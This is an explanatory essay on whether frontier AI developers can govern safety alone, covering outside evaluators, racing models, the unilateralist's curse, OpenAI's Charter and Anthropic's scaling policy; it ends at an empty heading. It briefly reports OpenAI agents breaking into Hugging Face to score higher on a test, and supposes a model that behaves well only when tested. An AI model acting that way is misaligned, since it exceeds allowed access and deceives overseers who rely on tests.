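# Whether AI developers can act alone on safety, and what partnerships with outside ethics and safety organisations achieve

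## What acting alone means, and who the outside organisations are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Several of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, although definitions vary. Frontier developers make most of the decisions about how safe their systems need to be. Over the past decade they have brought in outsiders, usually voluntarily, to advise them, test their models or examine their practices. People disagree about how much those outsiders have achieved and whether developers could manage without them.

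There is no official list of frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and France's Mistral. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age*, Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Because the rules depend on a company's size, a small company with a very capable model would be exempt.

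The four decisions that matter most for safety are what to train, what to test, when to release and what to disclose. In late 2026, developers still make nearly all of them themselves.

Anthropic is deciding for itself when to train its next model. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the initial stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted better security and better alignment, which is the match between a model's behaviour and human intentions. Anthropic will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to start. Developers in the United States also largely pick their own tests and decide who else may run them. In his essay, Amodei asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license.

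The clearest exceptions to developers acting alone involve the release of models. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on 12 June 2026, on national security grounds, and lifted the block on 30 June. OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. So a government can intervene, at least for some weeks, when it sees a security threat.

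Disclosure depends heavily on the developer's willingness. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and nothing required them to. Even a legal duty to disclose can be unclear. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems that OpenAI did not report. LawAI attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about what the duty covers.

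A developer acts alone on safety when nobody outside the company can change its decisions. It can consult outside experts and still act alone if it is free to ignore them.

### Three claims that people run together

"Developers should not act alone on safety" can mean at least three things: that a developer *cannot secure safety* alone, that it *should not decide* alone, or that it *will not restrain itself* alone. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the other two, and different evidence bears on each.

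The claim that a developer cannot secure safety alone is about ability. Its staff may miss flaws in their own model, and even if they catch every flaw, they cannot make other companies' models safe. Amodei writes, in an essay passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If those gaps are right, a company that spent a year perfecting its safeguards before training anything new would probably be passed by a rival, possibly one without comparable safeguards. Amodei concludes that only law can secure universal compliance, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

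The claim that a developer should not decide alone is about legitimacy, so it would apply even to a company whose engineers never made a mistake. A good record can make a developer's decisions less worrying without showing that it had the right to make them. The people who bear the risk from a new model mostly have no say in whether the company builds it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Where to set such a limit isn't only an engineering question. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar wants the law to prohibit AI too powerful for humans to control, which would take that choice away from companies. The AI safety researcher William Saunders makes a more modest proposal. For "high risk decisions", where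 reasonable arguments suggest that an option carries some risk of disaster, he wants the people deciding to adopt principles that limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong.

The claim that AI developers will not restrain themselves alone is a prediction about incentives, so their conduct is evidence for or against it. The Future of Life Institute says it worries that competition may reward profits over safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Anthropic's training delay is evidence against the claim, since no law required it. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day of trading proves little, especially as the essay announcing the delay covered much else, but the rise doesn't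 fit the view that investors punish every act of caution.

Amodei also thinks restraint can spread between companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi likes this mechanism but objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic also pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence by staying at the front of AI development.

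Each claim implies a different remedy. If developers lack ability, shared tests and outside review may be enough, and the outsiders need no power. If developers lack the right to decide, better testing won't help, because the decision needs someone with a public mandate. If they lack the incentive, breaking a promise has to have consequences, whether through publicity, a contract or a law.

Developers themselves now say some version of all this. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and described them as a variety of proposals without clear rules. These companies are hardly disinterested. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", by which he meant rules that giants can afford and startups can't.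 (Capture usually means something broader, the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.)

### The kinds of outside organisation

An outside organisation is a body that the developer does not own. The kinds overlap a good deal.

Evaluators test models or examine a developer's safety practices and report what they find. The best known is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic in 2026, at the company's invitation. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Some evaluators, called embedded evaluators, now work inside the developer for weeks or months. Auditors do narrower work, examining models or practices against a stated standard.

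Civil-society groups campaign, publish and criticise, mostly without the company's cooperation. The Future of Life Institute, for example, grades AI companies without asking their permission. Seven researchers and governance experts set the 2026 grades, using public data and information the companies chose to send. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute can influence companies only by embarrassing them, which it calls reputational pressure. Academics are similarly free to publish, but they usually lack access to the companies too.

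An industry body is separate from any one company but still part of the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms police themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. A multi-stakeholder body has civil-society groups and academics as members as well as companies.

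Public institutes belong to governments. Some of them test models, and others, like the EU's AI Office, receive reports from developers. Ethics boards are panels of outsiders whom a company appoints to advise it. They usually have no power to make decisions.

### Ethics and safety

Outsiders also differ in what they worry about. AI ethics researchers study discrimination, rights, labour and other harms that people already suffer. AI safety researchers study loss of control, where an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can correct it. They also study catastrophic misuse, such as an attacker using a model to build a weapon.

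Ethics and safety researchers tend to ask different questions about a model that screens job applications. An ethics researcher would ask whether it rejects women more often than men, whether rejected applicants can appeal, and who decided that a machine should do this at all. A safety researcher would be more likely to ask whether the model pursues the goal its designers intended or has learned to score well without doing the job. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the difference as one between justice and control. They trace the safety community to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and their arguments about human extinction, and the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology.

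Ethics and safety researchers have long quarrelled. Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers complain that calls for "justice" are too broad for engineers to turn easily into changes to a model's training. Both complaints have some merit, but neither shows that the harms the other side worries about are unreal.

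The depth of the split between AI safety and AI ethics research is hard to measure. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by safety and ethics keywords, and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between camps. But the same keyword count classed 51% of the authors with two or more papers as "mixed", so quite a few researchers write about both subjects, even if they seldom write with people from the other camp.

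Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at content instead. They had a language model score 3,555 papers on how directly each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. It classed only 59 papers as what the researchers call critical bridging, which means addressing the disagreements while working on a shared problem. The scoring is rough. When the researchers first scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was moderate at best, and it improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. Part of the 95.4% is ordinary specialisation, since a paper on one technical bug has no particular reason to discuss the other field. Kasirzadeh lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind as well as a university, so academics are not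 always complete outsiders either.

AI safety and AI ethics overlap more in subject matter than in people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields working on how to explain a model's outputs, faulty benchmarks, auditing, malicious use and weak governance. They overlap most directly on value alignment, where safety researchers supply methods for training a model on human preferences and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are.

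Because of the split, a developer choosing an outside partner is also choosing which harms get attention. The mandatory testing that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, which are all safety subjects. An evaluator could do that work well and never find out whether the model discriminates. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's experts grade both current harms and existential safety.

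### Six questions for every partnership

A company can use outside involvement to look responsible without changing its conduct. Critics call this ethics washing, and it's hard to tell from a press release whether it is happening. Six questions help identify it, whether the outside involvement is an ethics board, a joint pledge or an embedded evaluator.

1. Who chose the outsiders? A company that picks its own examiners can pick people who already share its view of the risks. Under the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

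2. Who paid them? Direct fees are the obvious problem, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also points out that many experts in the field hold shares in frontier companies. An auditor with no such stake may still suspect that future work, or continued access, depends on favourable findings.

3. What could they see? At one end is black-box access, where evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is insufficient for a rigorous audit, in a paper that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites. At the other end is employee-like access, which means tools, documents and staff close to what the developer's own risk team has.

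4. What could they publish? Some developers keep a redaction right, which lets them remove information from a report before it appears. A publication veto goes further and lets the developer stop the report altogether. An evaluator who sees everything and can publish nothing informs only the company.

5. Could they stop anything? Most outsiders can only advise. Governments have more power, and California's proposals of November 2026, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report, include emergency shutdowns as well as independent monitors in the labs.

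6. What happened when they disagreed? As long as both sides want the same thing, nobody can tell whether the outsiders had any influence. The informative cases are those where the outsiders said no and the company wanted to go ahead. Many partnerships have no public record of such a case, and that silence is ambiguous: the company may have behaved well, or the outsiders may have had no way to make an objection known.

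## The argument that no single organisation should govern AGI, and the replies

Whoever governs AGI decides when to train it, who may use it and what limits to put on it. People who don't want one organisation to hold all that power usually argue from error, competition, legitimacy or the "unilateralist's curse". The curse is that when any one of several parties could act, the most optimistic tends to do so. Some of these arguments only justify letting outsiders see what a developer is doing, while others justify giving them a share in the decision.

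### Developers miss their own mistakes

A developer's staff can be wrong about their own model. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that neural networks are hard to interpret, which makes their failures hard to predict. An overconfident company may then spend too little on precautions, or release a system that causes unintended harm. All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were partly describing their own employer's position.

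Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. The developer's check misses 20 of them, and an outside evaluator's weaker check would miss 30 on its own. If the two checks miss faults independently, the evaluator will miss 30% of the 20 faults the developer missed, so adding the weaker check still cuts the undetected faults at release from 20 to 6.

The developer's and evaluator's mistakes may not be independent, though. Both may use the same public benchmarks, and the evaluator may rely on the developer to say which parts of the model need attention. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could fool both. The developer still catches 80 faults, but if the evaluator misses everything the developer missed, the other 20 all remain. So an evaluator that works differently from the developer may be more useful than one that catches more faults but works the same way.

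The usual reply is that outsiders didn't train the model and may not know where its weak points are. Askell and colleagues accept that regulators have this problem, and may be too strict or too lax if they can't tell how risky a system is. Askell and colleagues also worry that regulation may be too slow for the technology. If Amodei is right that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a two-month review could use up most of a company's lead. Outside review can also increase the risk of theft, since every extra organisation with access to a model or to unpublished results is another place someone could steal them from.

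These are good reasons to be careful about how outsiders work, but they don't show that outside checks are useless. In the example, the less capable evaluator still found 14 of the 20 remaining faults. Outsiders also know less partly because the developer usually decides what they may see. Evaluators could save time by starting during training, and could reduce leaks by working only on the developer's secure computers. But the more they depend on the developer's tools and explanations, the more likely they are to share its blind spots.

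The argument from error therefore supports little more than outside scrutiny, as long as the developer fixes the faults that evaluators find. The developer would need a stronger arrangement only if it tended to ignore unfavourable findings, and competition is one reason it might.

### Competition and the racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

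A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

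The three researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In one case, there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or total safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

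Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.1 would choose a safety level of 0.1 and so run a 90% risk of disaster.

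With μ set to 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The direction of each effect matters more than the percentages, which aren't forecasts because nobody knows the real values of μ or e. Risk goes up with enmity and usually with the number of teams. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that cut corners. Risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, so an evaluator who published how capable every AI system was could make the race in this model more dangerous. However, Armstrong and colleagues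 note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

The model leaves out anything that might reward a team for being careful. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and the race ends when somebody wins. Askell and colleagues focus on these missing rewards, noting that drug companies also gain from being first but don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies had weaker incentives of this kind in 2019. Buyers couldn't easily judge how safe an AI system was, and much of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on people who hadn't bought it.

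Askell and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem. Every company would prefer a world in which all of them were careful. But each one, given what it expects the others to do, gains by spending less on safety and moving faster. If they all do this, they end up in roughly the same places in the race, with more dangerous systems. Five things make cooperation more likely:

- the companies trust each other
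- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- a company gains little by cheating on the others
- they all lose a lot if everyone cheats

An outside evaluator can help developers trust each other by checking that rivals are taking the precautions they promised. But it can do little about the serious problem a developer faces if it pauses while its rivals continue. Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

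Some people inside the companies now describe their situation in similar terms. In July 2026, OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, went further, saying "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

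Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom has been a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic set out to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially. He now thinks this isn't enough and wants the whole industry to slow how fast it improves its models. Anthropic's own history fits the racing model well, because Amodei left OpenAI to found a company that would take safety more seriously, and this added another competitor. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models.

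### Agreements between rivals and competition law

An agreement is the obvious remedy if rivals can't trust each other to slow down, but competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements that hurt their customers. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage companies from even clearly useful cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing information. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

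Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the related complaint that pacing itself would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. A company near the front of the race does have an obvious interest in everyone else slowing down.

Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree not to compete by cutting safety and still compete on everything else. An agreement that they will all run certain tests before release is one example. An agreed pause is more worrying for competition, because it delays better products for customers and gives the companies practice at coordinating. A pause might still be worth it if the danger is large enough, but the companies that benefit from it shouldn't be the only ones to judge that.

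Amodei prefers a law because it could impose the same limits without any agreement between rivals, and would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative objects, much as David Sacks did, that heavy rules would stifle new companies. The size thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal partly address that objection, though a startup would still face the rules once it grew.

Competition therefore supports binding rules for every serious competitor, with outsiders checking that companies follow them. But it doesn't show that a single organisation shouldn't govern AGI, because in the racing model a team with a large enough lead can take every safety precaution and still win. Somebody who cared only about the race might well prefer one dominant developer to six closely matched ones, and would need one of the other arguments to object to that.

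### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who cared only about the common good could do harm by deciding separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each agent in a well-meaning group can take a step that affects all the others, and each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

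Suppose six developers can each release a dangerous kind of model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe, independently of the others. With only one developer, the chance of a release would be 10%. With six, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 47%, even though no developer has become more careless.

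Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner valued the item more highly than every other bidder did, and so may well have paid too much. Similarly, a developer that releases a model after five others declined has probably underestimated the danger.

With six developers, one mistake is enough for a dangerous release, so the risk is lower when they all make the same mistakes. If they all relied on the same flawed test, and so were always wrong together, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 47% back to 10%. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect when an internal check is combined with an external one, because a fault gets through only if both checks miss it, and that is more likely when they have the same blind spots.

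Outside scrutiny reduces the curse but doesn't remove it. Suppose each developer also needed approval from an evaluator that wrongly passes 30% of dangerous models, with errors independent of everyone else's. Each developer's rate of dangerous releases would fall from 10% to 3%, and the chance that at least one of the six releases a dangerous model would fall to about 17%. This requires the evaluator to have the power to block a release. If the six developers voted instead, and released only when at least four of them thought it safe, the chance of a dangerous release would be about 0.1%.

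Giving every developer a veto would block too many safe releases. Suppose each developer also wrongly judges a safe release dangerous 10% of the time. If all six had to agree to a release, they would block a safe one about 47% of the time. If four of the six were enough, they would block it less than 2% of the time. A majority rule looks much better than a veto on these numbers, although real developers' mistakes would overlap and their votes would reflect their commercial interests.

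Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting unilaterally. A published reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, quotes their concession that history doesn't clearly support this principle. People have done good things without waiting for everyone else to agree. An employee who publishes a warning about a dangerous model, for instance, may be right to act unilaterally, but a rule against all unilateral action would prevent the warning.

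The reply is fair against a general rule, but it's less convincing for steps that nobody can undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have downloaded them. So the curse supports shared decision-making for a fairly small set of irreversible and very dangerous steps. For ordinary releases, the delay and the lost variety of judgement could easily do more harm than shared decision-making prevents. Expected profit would make the problem worse than the original argument assumes, because it gives a developer an extra reason to believe a release is safe.

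### The people who bear the risk have no say

Legitimacy is separate from how well a developer does its job. A pedestrian hit by a badly made car never agreed to the manufacturer's safety budget, and most people affected by an AI disaster would never have agreed to the developer's. Askell and colleagues add that future generations can't penalise a company or stop it from harming them.

Altman has accepted much of this argument. In *Our principles* (2026) he writes, "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", and asks for democratic processes so that key decisions are "not just made by AI labs". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a blog post from the same month in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". His solution was for "no one to have the ring". Mint's *'People must remain in control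 of future'* reports that by the end of the year he was saying society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf's question would remain even if Amodei were completely sincere, because it concerns who has the right to set the pace.

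Critics of the legitimacy argument can ask who has a better claim to govern AGI. Six companies voting together don't represent the public any more than one company does, and nobody elected the evaluators either. A national government answers to its own citizens, but an AI system released in one country affects people in many others.

Governments can also misuse control over AI. Desmarais reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude. Anyone who sides with Anthropic in that dispute has a reason to want developers to keep some independence from the state.

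That reason supports limits on what governments may do with AI, such as courts and legislatures that can overrule an administration, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone else. Legitimacy is the clearest argument for sharing decisions, and specifically for sharing them with a public body, since other companies and hired experts have no mandate.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

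OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for proper precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

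This is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues would recommend, since they thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. The promise also lowers enmity, because OpenAI would count a careful rival's success as a success for its own mission.

The wording lets OpenAI judge for itself whether the rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, several might have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and it isn't obvious which should assist which.

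The promise probably still formally stands, but OpenAI no longer gives it any prominence. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. Altman's principles of April 2026 don't mention it, and Desmarais concluded from this that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion goes a little further than the two documents support, since the principles don't withdraw the promise. They offer something weaker instead. Altman expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would start such a period or promise to stop competing.

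OpenAI's more recent statements favour competition among many companies, whereas the promise in its 2018 Charter would have left fewer independent projects. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Mint reports that OpenAI wants many companies to succeed, without one emerging as the sole winner.

### A single joint project

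Some people want to go further than the Charter and bring all frontier development into one joint project run by several governments or companies. They often compare it to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European countries pays for. The racing model gives the idea some support, because a single team has no rivals to outrun and so no reason to cut its precautions. A single project also avoids the unilateralist's curse, at least while nobody outside it can build the same thing.

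That last condition would be hard to meet. A project that combined only the American companies would still be racing against Chinese ones, perhaps with a larger lead. To end the race, its members would need to stop anyone else from training comparable models, and rival governments would need to trust each other with a technology they all want for military purposes.

The bigger objection is that a joint project concentrates power. Whoever controlled it would control the only AGI, and people who disliked its decisions would have no other developer to turn to. Faults would also be harder to catch. Separate developers each have their own staff who might notice a fault, and they can compare their models with their rivals'. The staff of a joint project would share the same habits and all have a stake in its success. The project would therefore need outside evaluators more than any present developer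 does, but their work would be harder because they would have no other company to work with if the project shut them out.

A joint project counts as shared control only if its members can overrule whoever runs it in practice. If it had a weak board and a strong director, the four arguments against a single organisation would still apply. The members would also have to represent more than the founding companies. Otherwise, the project would pool those companies' power without giving the public any more say.

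A more modest arrangement keeps the developers separate but puts them all under the same rules, with a public body that can stop the few irreversible steps. OpenAI now supports something close to the shared rules. Mint reports that it wants common safety standards, so that careful companies don't lose out, and wants developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new capability threshold. Separate developers would still race each other up to whatever limit the rules set. The public body would also need enough expertise to know where that limit should be, which brings back the problem that outsiders know less than developers.

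## Developers that restrained themselves: Anthropic's pause pledge and the pauses of 2026

Until there are shared rules, a developer that wants to be more careful than its rivals has to accept the disadvantage alone. Anthropic promised in 2023 to accept it, but withdrew much of the promise in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training, although no law or agreement required it.

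### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights if the model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make a biological weapon. Each set of safeguards had a number, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what models requiring them would be like.

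Anthropic also promised to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Unfinished safeguards would hold up the next model, which gave the whole company a reason to finish them. The promise applied whatever other developers did. But Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

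The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) says it led the company to build better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous material in a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the rival frameworks and the laws do exist. It also says ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost, so meeting that level didn't show whether the company would accept a high one.

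### What version 3.0 changed

One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, and by the time a longer laboratory trial finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic introduced the safeguards in doubtful cases, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

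Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but they moved slowly. Its third reason was that one company might not be able to reach the higher safety levels alone. The think tank RAND has described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

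All this rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ greatly, as they do for models that could help an expert team make a new kind of biological weapon. Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that such a model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Making that argument would probably require security close to RAND's SL4, one level below SL5. Anthropic itself plans to extend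 protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

The promise to pause still applies in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
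- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is where the 2023 pledge would have mattered most. The promise about having a lead closely matches the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes as much care as its lead allows. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeats this. A promise to consider a pause is much weaker than a promise to pause, and Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

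Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its use of safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved closer to both companies' approach with version 3.0 of its own policy.

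The main objection is that a pledge to pause is only worth having when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before pausing became expensive. The Future of Life Institute has complained that the largest companies weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful, which fits this timing. Any developer can also make Anthropic's argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them pauses. A company that will pause regardless of its rivals at least gives them some reason to trust it.

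In Anthropic's defence, it could have kept the pledge on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that its models would always comply. It considered doing so but decided that this would undermine the point of the policy. Its argument about pausing alone is also plausible if rivals are close behind and less careful. But Anthropic itself judges whether they are, and it has a strong commercial interest in the answer.

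Version 3.0 gives outsiders a larger role in checking that judgement. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. It must get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to assess the risk. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but since late April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, has had to approve the choice. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see an almost complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements, as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

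Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead, and the reviewers can't stop them. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

### The pauses of 2026

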